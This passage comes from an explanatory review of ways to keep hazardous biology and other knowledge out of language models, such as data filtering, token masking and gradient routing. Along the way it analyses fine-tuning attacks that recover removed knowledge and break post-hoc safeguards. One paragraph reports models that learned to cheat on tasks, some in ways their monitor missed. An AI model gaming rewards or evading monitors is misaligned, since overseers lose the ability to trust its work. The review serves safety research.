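In the second stage, a classifier checks the flagged documents again. The classifier is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on 198,184 labelled documents to output the probability that a text belongs to the target domain. Most of the labelled text came from scientific papers, but hazardous knowledge might also appear in other forms, so they had a language model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. The classifier processes a long document in chunks, and the filter discards the whole document if any chunk scores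 above 0.0105, a probability of just over 1%.

The researchers mainly compare two filters. The strong filter uses the word list alone and removes every document it flags, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter does the same in pretraining but adds the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96%. Both deliberately remove a lot of harmless text. Another version, with the classifier's threshold set at 0.5, removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. The word list therefore removes about nine documents for every one that the classifier rates as more likely than not to be hazardous.

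Filtering added little to the computation needed for training. Training a model took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Running both filtering stages on all the data, including preparing the classifier, added 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83%. The weak filter added 0.61%. The overhead was larger in GPU time, probably because the small classifier didn't keep the GPUs (the chips that do the training) fully busy. Filtering occupied 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training one model. A developer can reuse a filtered corpus for many models.

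### What the filtered models knew

WMDP is a poor test for this purpose because a model can get many of its questions right without knowing any biology. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 of 1,273 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the answer options alone, and kept the other 868 as a "robust" set. They also made a cloze version, which doesn't show the model the options together. Instead, the model computes how probable each answer is as a continuation of the question, adjusted for length, and the most probable answer counts as its choice.

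The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 25% on the two biology tests. The last column averages MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

| Filter | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages in both phases | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

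The filtered models scored at or barely above chance on the cloze test, but still about 10 points above chance on multiple choice. Some of that margin is probably test-taking skill, and some may be sound inference from the general biology that the filter left in, which a perfect reference model could also make. The strong filter removed nearly twice as many annealing documents as the weak one but had no clear advantage on the target domain, so many of the extra documents it removed would probably have taught the models little about that domain.

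Filtering left general ability mostly intact. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter hardly lowered it. The model trained with the weak filter had a higher average score than the unfiltered model, but nearly all of the difference comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. LAMBADA seems too unstable to show that the filter helped, since the unfiltered model scores 47.1% on it in one of the paper's tables and 51.9% in another.

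A low score could also mean that the filter had removed the material that teaches models how multiple-choice exams work. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the word list flagged. Each gained about 2 points on the robust set, so the gap between them stayed the same.

To save money for the filtering runs, the researchers trained only until the unfiltered model answered about half of the full WMDP biology questions correctly. Its final score was 52.8%, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a commercial model of similar size. Training a model for much longer would expose it to more of the documents that the filter misses, and this experiment cannot show how much it would learn from them.

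### Fine-tuning the filtered models

An attacker who has the weights can try to teach the model the missing biology. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this attack by fine-tuning each model on Li and colleagues' hazardous papers. They went through the papers twice in steps of 16 passages, which came to about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens and took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They ran the attack four times per model. Two runs adjusted all the parameters, and two used LoRA, a technique that uses less compute by training only a small addition to the weights.

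For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, with and without latent adversarial training. The filtered models withstood the fine-tuning better than either version and, by the researchers' estimate, resist more than ten times as much tampering as models with post-hoc safeguards. Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training held up better in only one comparison, which used multiple-choice questions and an attack that alters activations but not parameters.

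In a second experiment, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles that they used as harmless text. This is a better test of whether the knowledge is missing or hidden, because the main attack teaches the models biology, while harmless text can only uncover what they already know. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change, which suggests that they never had the knowledge.

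O'Brien and colleagues ran their attack for 10,000 steps, far more than most earlier researchers had used. Che and colleagues went up to 16, Deeb and Roger to 1,570, and the longest earlier attack that the paper lists, by Łucki and colleagues (2024), had 3,000. But O'Brien and colleagues say themselves that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps can run several thousand more for little money, and the whole attack used about 34 GPU-hours, roughly 0.2% of what it took to train the model. Because they stopped at a fixed number of steps, the experiment doesn't show how much training is needed to recover the capability. It only gives evidence that more is needed than with circuit breaking.

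They expect attackers to run short of good text before they run short of computing power. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on WMDP's data and questions, and a collection of truly dangerous documents might take more expertise to assemble than these fairly harmless papers did. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how the effort put into such a collection affects what a model learns from it. O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents their filter removed, to avoid giving attackers a ready-made collection.

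The researchers did test what an attacker could do with part of the material the filter removed. They took the 80,000 annealing documents that the classifier had scored highest and fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on those instead of the papers. With 150 million tokens of each, the papers raised scores more than the documents did, especially on the cloze test. An attacker with everything the filter removed would probably do better than one with only this selection.

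The terms in the word list, the source material for WMDP's questions and the text for the attack all came from the same collection of papers. This makes the attack hard to resist, because it exposes the model to the sources of the questions. It also favours the filter, because its word list was drawn from the material the questions cover. A developer facing a real threat may have no such collection to work from.

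The researchers tried to strengthen the filter in two ways. Adding false biology documents to the annealing data gave no clear further protection. Applying circuit breaking to the filtered models helped more, notably against prompts that contain example questions with answers or supply a relevant passage. Without circuit breaking, a filtered model can answer well from such a passage.

The results may not carry over from knowledge to dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues also tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues (2025), one of which had been trained on data without toxic and harmful text. They graded each model's compliance with harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. After full fine-tuning on harmful answers, the filtered model scored 0.56 and the other 0.55. When the prompt contained examples of compliance, the filtered model complied more, scoring 0.85 against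 0.67. They suggest this is because being rude or obliging, unlike knowing the facts of virology, doesn't require precise information from a small set of documents.

### Anthropic's 33%

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own filtering experiment in the same month, August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They put more work into choosing a classifier than O'Brien and colleagues did, comparing six methods.

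The filter that needed the least compute counted the names of dangerous agents in each document. Another used a "canary" model specialised in harmful text. If the canary predicts a document much better than an ordinary model does, the document probably resembles the harmful text the canary was trained on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions on what counts as harmful, performed best, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and 1 is perfect. Sonnet was too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller model on labelled examples and used that instead. It scored 0.94.

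These scores came from artificial documents. Language models had written the harmful ones as answers to WMDP questions and the harmless ones as answers to ordinary science questions. When the researchers filtered real web pages with the small classifier and used Sonnet to check what it had flagged, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data, even though Sonnet had come first in the test. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones, and that a written instruction conveys what counts as harmful less well than labelled examples do. They then used the small classifier alone.

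They then pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each. They report that filtering cut harmful knowledge by 33%. This is easy to misread. Accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is 2.9 percentage points. The 33% refers to the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would give:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

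The filtered model lost one third of its margin over guessing. Subtracting the guessing score makes sense, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors when the margin is this thin. Each accuracy has an uncertainty of ±0.4 points. If those are standard errors, the 33% loss is uncertain by about 6 points in either direction.

O'Brien and colleagues' filters look similar on this measure. On the full set of WMDP biology questions, their unfiltered model scored 52.8%, the strongly filtered one 39.9% and the weakly filtered one 41.2%, so the filters removed 46% and 42% of the margin over chance. The two experiments used different questions and corpora, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that Anthropic's drop in accuracy was small both because its model knew little at the start (the post describes it only as medium-sized) and because the filter missed some material.

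Scores did not drop significantly on MMLU, prose, code, or the chemistry and biology questions closest to the target. Results for mathematics varied between filtering thresholds. Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune the filtered models on harmful text, but proposed doing so in later work. Their experiment therefore supports the claim that filtering can lower a capability with little loss of other capabilities, but does not show how long the effect lasts under attack.

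### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Both projects keep or discard whole documents. If a long article on farming contains one paragraph about a virus, discarding the article loses useful text, but the paragraph stays in the training data if the article as a whole looks harmless. Language models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from English pages that quoted a few French phrases.

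Rathi and Radford (2026) filter training data token by token in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They use medicine as a proxy for unwanted knowledge, and the closest subject they retain is biology. They defined medicine mostly by the topics in three medical exams. Their definition includes virology, neurology and medical genetics but excludes psychiatry, public health and pregnancy.

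In one corpus of educational web pages, only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. In another 40% or so, medical tokens made up no more than a tenth of the text. A document-level classifier marked 18% of the documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were labeled medical. Removing those documents would needlessly discard the other half of their tokens and still leave medical passages in many of the remaining documents.

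Nobody has a large collection of text with every medical word marked, so Rathi and Radford made one with a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. They used an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. One Claude model briefly described what each feature responds to, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. About 600 reliable medical features remained.

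A token counts as medical if at least two of these features respond to it at least four standard deviations more strongly than usual. A token next to a medical one is then also labelled medical if at least one medical feature responds to it at all, and this step repeats until no more labels change. This matters for phrases such as "insert the catheter", where only the last word is obviously medical but a model can learn from the whole phrase what one does with a catheter.

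Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire corpus would take too much compute. Rathi and Radford labelled a sample of documents this way and trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million of their tokens. It consists of two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, with a simple linear rule applied to their combined activations. Reading in both directions helps because "virus" may refer to medicine or to computer security depending on what comes after it. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.894 on web text when built from 224-million-parameter models, compared with 0.812 for one built on ModernBERT-Large, the model in O'Brien and colleagues' filter.

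After labelling, the developer can hide the target tokens from training in two ways. Take the sentence "The nurse will insert the catheter after lunch", with "insert the catheter" marked as medical. In loss masking, the model still reads the whole sentence, but its predictions of the marked words don't count:

L = −Σ mₜ × ln pₜ

Here pₜ is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position t, and mₜ is 0 for marked tokens and 1 for all others. In the one-parameter model of virology, masking "receptor" would leave w at −1. In removal, the developer also replaces each marked token with a placeholder, so the input becomes "The nurse will ___ ___ ___ after lunch".

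Masking keeps sentences readable, which should help the model learn the rest. But the model can still learn a little about the masked words. To predict "after", it has to process "catheter", and training may adjust how it represents that word. Removing the words prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

Rathi and Radford compared token and document filtering on models of 521 million parameters. They varied how much of the corpus each filter removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, and measured the models' loss on medical and biological papers. For any given loss on medicine, the target domain, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology, so it removed as much medical capability while harming the related field less.

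The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, were also tested on exams after some training in answering questions. With either kind of filtering, they scored near chance on two medical exams but kept their scores on subjects outside medicine and biology. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores, but the two methods were about equal on everything the models were meant to retain. The methods differed more clearly when the models answered health questions in their own words. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food. The model trained on filtered documents also named food but gave the wrong microbes. A model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

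Answers like this are poor evidence of hidden medical knowledge, which is encouraging for prevention, but a model that invents causes for a disease is unsafe to consult. Token-filtered models can still learn to decline medical questions, which would be more useful than inventing an answer.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The best-known number from this work is that token removal slowed medical learning 7,000-fold in the 1.8-billion-parameter model, against about 30-fold for document filtering. It compares amounts of training computation. For models trained on unfiltered data, the loss on medical text falls with computation C roughly as

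L(C) = k × C^(−α)

where k and α are constants that the researchers can estimate from models of several sizes. They take the filtered model's medical loss, read off this curve how much computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss, and divide the computation that the filtered model used by that amount. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with one seven-thousandth of the training.

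The number is so large partly because loss falls slowly as computation grows. Under the formula, a slowdown of S multiplies the loss by S^α relative to training without filtering. If α were 0.05 (an illustrative value), a 7,000-fold slowdown would raise the loss by about 56%, and a 30-fold slowdown would raise it by about 19%. Token removal is still clearly more effective, but the two methods differ less in loss than in slowdown.

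The exact figure is also somewhat uncertain, because it probably depends on extending the curve to models smaller than most of those used to fit it. Rathi and Radford increased the training data in proportion to model size, so computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. One seven-thousandth of the computation would therefore correspond to a model of about 22 million parameters, while the smallest in their main series has 61 million. The trend is better supported, since token filtering beat document filtering at every size they tried, and the slowdown from both grew as the models got larger.

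The 7,000-fold slowdown in pretraining doesn't mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times the original computation to teach the model medicine. Rathi and Radford measured recovery separately, by fine-tuning models on medical papers until their loss matched that of the unfiltered model. They used the learning rate that got each model there fastest, and also tested unfiltered models treated with RMU.

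RMU looked strongest before the attack, with a medical loss about three times that of token removal, but its loss dropped steeply within a few steps once the attack began. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the RMU model did. The model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many as the RMU model, and the one trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many.

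Rathi and Radford's result for document filtering is much less favourable than O'Brien and colleagues' advantage of more than tenfold. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with circuit breaking, scored answers to exam questions instead of measuring loss, and set their filter to discard anything remotely suspicious, whereas Rathi and Radford set theirs to balance precision and recall. Medicine is probably also harder to remove from web text than specialist virology, because so many ordinary pages mention it. The durability of document filtering seems to depend heavily on the subject and on how much data the developer is willing to discard.

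Larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining compute, to recover the unwanted capability, whether their training data had been filtered or they had been treated with RMU. That share fell faster with model size for RMU, so filtering's advantage over RMU grew.

### Mistakes in the labels

Even the best of these classifiers makes mistakes. Measured against the labels from the sparse autoencoder, it was wrong on 11% of tokens. To see how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random before filtering, turning medical tokens into non-medical ones and the reverse. If the classifier's accuracy is a and the share of flipped labels is r, the new error rate is

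1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

The last term accounts for wrong labels that become right when flipped. If a is 0.89, flipping one label in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%.

A small increase in such errors made the filter much less effective when the classifier was good, but made little difference when it was already poor. This fits the idea that a model can learn a lot from a small amount of target-domain text, so that most of the benefit of filtering comes from removing the last few per cent. However, the errors were simulated with random flips, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of passage every time. It could therefore leave one part of the target domain almost intact while removing nearly all of another.

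A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removal, so that the filter removes anything slightly suspicious. Suppose a corpus has 100 medical tokens and 900 others. A cautious filter removes 80 of the medical tokens and 20 of the others, which leaves 20 medical tokens out of 900, or 2.2%. An aggressive filter removes 98 medical tokens and 400 others, which leaves 2 out of 502, or 0.4%. The medical share is less than a fifth of what the cautious filter left, but the aggressive filter also removed almost half the harmless text.

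Rathi and Radford tried this with loss masking, on models of up to 521 million parameters. With enough computation, aggressive filters came closer to the goal of a high loss on medicine and a low loss on everything else. A large model can still learn a retained subject if some text about it remains. At any given model size, however, aggressive filters also raised the loss on retained subjects. A company with plenty of data and computing power could accept that increase more easily than a small laboratory.

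O'Brien and colleagues had made the same choice when they set a threshold of about 1%. Their strong filter produced no clear gain, which suggests that the approach has limits.

Token classifiers have another advantage when labels are scarce. Rathi and Radford trained some of them on sentence or document labels, giving every token the label of the text it came from. These classifiers were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels, and the filters built on them still worked, though the gap grew with model size. They also used a small, weak classifier to label training data for a larger one. The larger classifier outperformed the smaller one when both classified tokens, but did worse when both classified documents. Learning from limited labels matters for dangerous subjects, where a developer may have only a few papers that experts have marked as hazardous and no more detailed labels.

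Filtering works better when it starts early. Rathi and Radford started masking at different points in pretraining and found that waiting until 40% of the way through made masking about ten times less effective, so a developer can't save much effort by filtering only the final part of the corpus. Rathi and Radford also argue that a company could train a filtered model for the public, then add the missing material late in training to make a second version for vetted users without starting again.

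### Influence and scale

All these filters remove text about the target domain, which isn't always the text that improves a model's abilities in it. A paper on viruses might add nothing to what a model can do, and a page on laboratory technique that never mentions a virus might add a lot. Chen et al. and Rathi and Radford both propose selecting text by its influence instead, which is its measured effect on the model's performance in the target domain.

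The idea follows from the training step. If a document produces the gradient g₁, and a set of target-domain exam questions produces the gradient g₂, then one small step of training on the document changes the loss on the questions by approximately

−η × (g₁ · g₂)

where g₁ · g₂ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. With g₁ = (1, 2), g₂ = (2, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1, the change is −0.1 × 4 = −0.4, so this document helps the model with the questions, whatever it is about. A filter could discard the documents with the most negative values. The calculation holds for one step at one moment in training, though, and the gradients change as the model learns. It also requires a gradient for every document, which is far more work than a word search. Both teams leave the method to future research, so there is no evidence yet that it would beat a good classifier.

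The greater uncertainty is how well filtering works on larger models. The trend in its favour comes from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues' work adds only one more size, 6.9 billion, on a different subject. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because larger models learn more from each example and a sufficiently capable one might learn the target domain from the few passages that any filter misses. They call for experiments beyond 7 billion parameters.

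## Confining the material to parameters that can be deleted

Every filter misses some passages, and the model learns from them. Localization instead steers what the model learns about the target domain into reserved parameters, which the developer later deletes. Several experiments suggest that passages about the domain mostly change the reserved parameters even when nobody has labelled them. If so, deleting those parameters can remove knowledge that a filter would have let through.

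### Gradient routing

In an ordinary training step, any example can change any parameter. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting the developer decide which parameters each example may change.

Training computes gradients by backpropagation, which starts from the loss and works backward through the network, calculating how much each unit's output contributed to the error. Gradient routing multiplies the signal on each connection by a number α that depends on the example. If a unit v feeds into several units u, its routed gradient is

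G(v) = Σ α(v,u) × G(u) × ∂u/∂v

where the sum runs over all the units u. If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. If α is 0 on a connection, the example sends no correction back through it, and parameters that could only have received a correction by that path stay as they were. The set of α values for an example is its mask. The forward pass, in which the model reads the text and makes its prediction, does not change.

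Cloud and colleagues first used this method to remove a subject from a language model of 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. They targeted stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands, which made up about a fifth of the data. They added new units to the network, routed certain words from those stories to the new units, and deleted the units after training. When some of the tree stories had no label, routing removed the subject more thoroughly than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the model on 64 tree stories. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed. When every tree story had a label, the filtered model was the hardest to reteach.

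Cloud and colleagues then applied the method to virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Each layer of a language model contains a set of hidden units, called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), that processes the text one position at a time. They chose 20 tokens, including "virus", "COVID", "RNA" and the much less specific "cell", and routed them to 80 of these units in each of the first eight layers.

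Deleting the units raised the loss on Li and colleagues' hazardous biology papers by 1.69, but raised it even more on ordinary web text, by 1.94. The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary text, then retrained it for 20 steps on two samples of the hazardous text. Afterward, the loss was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion on hazardous text and 0.032 higher on ordinary text. This means the model assigned the correct next token about 17% less probability on average in hazardous text (e^(−0.182) ≈ 0.83) and 3% less in ordinary text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the calculation only reduced the increase on hazardous text from 0.182 to 0.171, so the effect was not limited to those tokens.

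This result was promising but modest. An attack with two samples is very mild, and the figures compare the model with itself before deletion, not with a model trained on filtered text.

### The SGTM algorithm

A year later, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, published an improved version called Selective GradienT Masking, or SGTM.

The developer first splits the parameters into marked and unmarked ones. Besides its MLP, each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. In every layer, Shilov and colleagues typically reserve one of 32 heads and 64 of the MLP's few thousand hidden units. The weights leading into and out of these heads and units are marked. Everything else is unmarked, normally including the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token.

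The developer then sorts the training data into three groups: examples that a classifier confidently assigns to the target domain, examples that it confidently assigns to the retained domain, and everything else.

| Training example | Forward pass | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target domain | Uses the whole network | Marked only |
| Labelled as retained domain | Treats marked parameters as zero | Unmarked only |
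| Unlabelled | Uses the whole network | All |

For a target example, the training code calculates all the gradients as usual, then sets those of the unmarked parameters to zero before the optimizer applies them. When training ends, the developer permanently sets the marked parameters to zero. The rule for retained examples prepares the model for this by training the rest of the network without the marked parameters.

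The earlier method blocked the error signal partway through the network. This distorted the gradients of parameters that the developer wasn't trying to protect, and it still let target text change the weights leading out of the masked layers. SGTM avoids both problems by discarding gradients only after computing them.

A toy network with two parameters shows the steps. Let r be unmarked and f marked, and let the model choose between "receptor" and "ribosome" with

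p(receptor) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r + f)))

The model starts with r = −1 and f = 0, so p is 0.27. The first example is a labelled virology sentence whose next token is "receptor". The gradient is p − 1 = −0.73 for both parameters. With a learning rate of 0.5, ordinary training would raise both by 0.37. SGTM sets r's gradient to zero, so r stays at −1 and only f rises, to 0.37. This raises p to 0.35, so the model has learned something. Deleting f returns p to exactly 0.27. After the ordinary step, deleting f would have left r at −0.63 and p at 0.35, so the model would have kept some of the virology.

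The next example is a labelled sentence from general cell biology whose next token is "ribosome". SGTM treats f as zero, which makes p(receptor) 0.27 again and p(ribosome) 0.73. The gradient for r is 0.27, so r falls to −1.13. The marked parameter, f, did not affect the prediction, so it stays at 0.37.

### Absorption

An unlabelled virology sentence can change both parameters, so some of what the model learns from it may remain after deletion. Less remains if the marked parameter, f, already helps predict the next token, because there is less error for the unmarked parameter, r, to correct. Suppose that many labelled sentences have raised f to 3 while r is still −1.13. If the next token is "receptor", the model already gives it a probability of 0.87, so the gradient is only −0.13 and r rises by 0.07. If f were zero, the probability would be 0.24 and r would rise by 0.38, more than five times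 as much.

Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In their account, routing some target text creates features in the reserved region that are useful for similar text, including unlabelled examples. These features reduce the error on those examples, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

Routing one token can also affect related tokens. In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed a single token, "California", to one number in its internal activations. After training, the tokens most closely associated with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed.

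Absorption requires the reserved region to be active when the model trains on unlabelled text. DEMix, an earlier modular design, gives each subject its own module and runs only that module on the subject's text. In Cloud and colleagues' experiment with the tree stories, DEMix treated unlabelled stories as retained text and ran them with the target module switched off. The other module therefore learned about trees, and deleting the target module no longer removed that knowledge.

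Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring gradients in a trained SGTM model with all masks switched off. They divided the size of each group's gradient by the size of its parameters because the marked group is much smaller. Target text produced relatively larger updates in the marked parameters than in the unmarked ones, and retained text did the opposite. But the unmarked parameters received updates of similar size from both kinds of text. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, but they did not measure direction. The model had also been trained with perfect labels, so the measurement shows what happens once the knowledge is in place and is weaker evidence of how it gets there when labels are poor.

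### Spanish stories and leakage

To control the labels exactly, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and in Spanish translation, with Spanish as the target domain. They hid the labels of some Spanish stories, as if a classifier had missed them.

When filtering missed even a few Spanish stories, the model's loss on Spanish fell sharply. With SGTM, it fell much more slowly as more stories were missed. When 1% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the SGTM model ended training with almost as high a loss on Spanish as a model trained on English alone. It also learned English less well, with a final loss about equal to what the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training. But at any given loss on English, the SGTM model had a higher loss on Spanish than the filtered model, so slower learning overall doesn't fully explain the difference.

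Its advantage in removing Spanish disappeared only when the classifier found every Spanish story. It was largest when the classifier found between 40% and 80% of them, well below the 98% that O'Brien and colleagues' word list achieved on their test set.

The researchers also measured leakage, meaning how much the model learns from missed target text that deletion fails to remove. They trained ordinary models on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish, and found the amount that gave the same loss on Spanish as the SGTM model after deletion. Then

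leakage = Spanish tokens the ordinary model needed / unlabelled Spanish tokens the SGTM model read

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but did no better than an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Its leakage was therefore 0.965 / 144, or about 0.007. A filtered model has a leakage of 1 by definition, because it learns normally from any text the filter misses.

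Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 until more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. This is encouraging given Rathi and Radford's worry about filtering for larger models, but the size range is only eightfold, and even the largest model is tiny.

The exact leakage values may also make the method look better than it is. Deleting parameters can make a model give extremely low probabilities to certain tokens, which raises the loss even if the model still has the knowledge. Elsewhere in the paper, Shilov and colleagues correct for this by training a small adjustment to the output probabilities, but they left the correction out of the leakage measurements for simplicity. Spanish is also probably easier to confine than most subjects, because so many of its words never appear in English text.

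### Biology in Wikipedia

In a more realistic test, researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The target domain was biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The researchers took their labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier and gave each article only one topic, so an article labelled as medicine could still contain plenty of biology.

The paper compares SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, the table shows an estimate of how much less computation, as a percentage, an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A high percentage means that the method removed a lot of knowledge, which is the goal for biology but damage in other subjects.

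| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5 to 6 |

SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either filter. It kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter but less than the weak one, so a developer who cares a great deal about medicine might still prefer the weak filter. Shilov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they targeted military history and warfare.

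The paper gives SGTM's penalty on general knowledge as 6% in one place and 5% in another, both relative to a model that learned everything. The filtered models did better than that model on general knowledge because they trained for the same number of steps, with other articles replacing the ones removed. SGTM's penalty relative to the weak filter is therefore closer to 15%.

To test how well the removal lasted, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched the ordinary model's. The ordinary model treated with RMU needed 13 million biology tokens, and the SGTM model needed 92 million. The paper's abstract reports this sevenfold difference, but it isn't specific to SGTM, since the strictly filtered model also needed 92 million tokens and the weakly filtered one 85 million. SGTM's advantage is a better balance between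 removing biology and keeping other subjects when the labels are imperfect.

The need for 92 million tokens would hinder an attacker who lacks biology text more than one who lacks computing power. The whole corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the attacker needs roughly two-thirds as much text on the subject as the developer had. The attack took only 350 training steps, less than 4% of the number in pretraining.

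SGTM's higher loss on general knowledge might have made its removal of biology knowledge look more durable than it was. To test this, the researchers attacked filtered models from earlier in training, when their general loss matched SGTM's. SGTM's loss on biology fell faster than the weakly filtered model's at first, then followed the same path. Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM had removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially, but that much of it was harder to recover.

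A single training run could in principle produce two models, a complete one for vetted users and one without the marked parameters for everybody else. The standard version of SGTM doesn't achieve this, because even the complete model learns biology poorly. An ordinary model could match its loss on biology with 85% less computation. The likely reason is that biology text can adjust only a few marked units, which can't learn much on their own. When the researchers reserved more units and let biology text change the embeddings and some of the output weights, the figure for the complete model fell to 30%. After deletion it was 88%, so the public model kept more biology than a filtered one would have.

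### Several modules and larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes GRAM, a method for producing many versions of a model from one training run. GRAM adds a small module to each MLP for every restricted subject. Text on a subject runs through the shared core and that subject's module. Training on this text always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment. To keep the core from depending on the modules, training on general text switches on a random module in a fraction of the steps. The developer later removes the modules a given user shouldn't have.

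The researchers trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They tested five versions, one with no module and four with one module each. These versions performed about as well as five separate models trained on filtered data, using a fifth of the computation. Combining modules did not weaken them, so keeping or deleting each of the four could provide 16 versions.

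A simpler method did about as well as GRAM in the basic comparison. The researchers trained a model on the general text alone, then used LoRA to train a separate set of added weights, called an adapter, on each subject. This resembles Rathi and Radford's suggestion of filtering first and adding the missing material later for vetted users. Unlike GRAM's modules, the adapters interfered with one another when several were on at once. But a developer with good labels who needs only one or two versions may have little reason to prefer GRAM.

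The case for GRAM is stronger when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels and measured how much of its training an ordinary model would need to match each method on the excluded subjects. It would need 85% to match filtering or the adapters, and 60% to match GRAM. GRAM clearly removed more, probably because of absorption, though the researchers haven't tested this directly. A score of 60% is still far from zero, but a reference model would not score zero either.

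Roland and colleagues also ran the largest scaling test of localization during pretraining, with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, those trained on filtered data fell further behind ordinary models on the excluded subjects but kept up on the others, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of the filtered models. The evidence is weakest at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, where the researchers trained only one model of each kind. At 5 billion, GRAM's score on virology, the one restricted subject it was meant to keep in this test, was oddly high, which they attribute to the training settings.

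The scaling test is limited evidence about dangerous knowledge for two reasons. It used complete labels, so absorption of unlabelled text has not been tested in GRAM models above 800 million parameters. And its fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens per subject, compared with the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models.

Routing can also confine behaviour. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it to isolate and delete habits of cheating on tasks. They did this in models of up to 8 billion parameters that learned from rewards and in a 32-billion-parameter model that learned from examples. In the smaller models, routing also worked against forms of cheating that the researchers' monitor could not detect.

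### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of masking to models of 26 to 35 billion parameters that already have the knowledge. This is post-hoc unlearning, but also the largest test of deleting knowledge along with the parameters that hold it.

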